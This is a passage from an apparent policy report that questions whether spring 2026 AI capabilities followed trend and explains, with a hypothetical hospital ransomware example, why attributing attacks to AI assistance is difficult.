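Meserole argues that the abilities of the spring 2026 models followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. If so, companies and governments could have prepared for them earlier. But part of the evidence is a benchmark for ordinary software engineering, on which Mythos Preview scored 93 percent against a forecast of 87. Epoch AI and AISI used hacking tests, and both found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. AI developers fund the Forum and have an interest in making such progress look orderly.

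#### Why causes are hard to assign

Suppose ransomware attacks on hospitals rise from 100 to 150 in a year, and investigators find AI-written code in 60 of the 150. From this evidence, AI could have caused anywhere from none to all 60 of those attacks. If the attackers would have written the code themselves in all 60 cases, AI caused none of the increase. If none of the 60 would have happened without AI, attacks would otherwise have fallen from 100 to 90.

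To narrow the range, investigators would have to know what the attackers could have done with their next-best tools, which is the same comparison that uplift trials are designed to make. They seldom can, because the information is split between the AI company, which can see what an attacker asked its model to do but not always what happened to the victim, and the victim, who sees the damage but not the requests. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company sees the requests.
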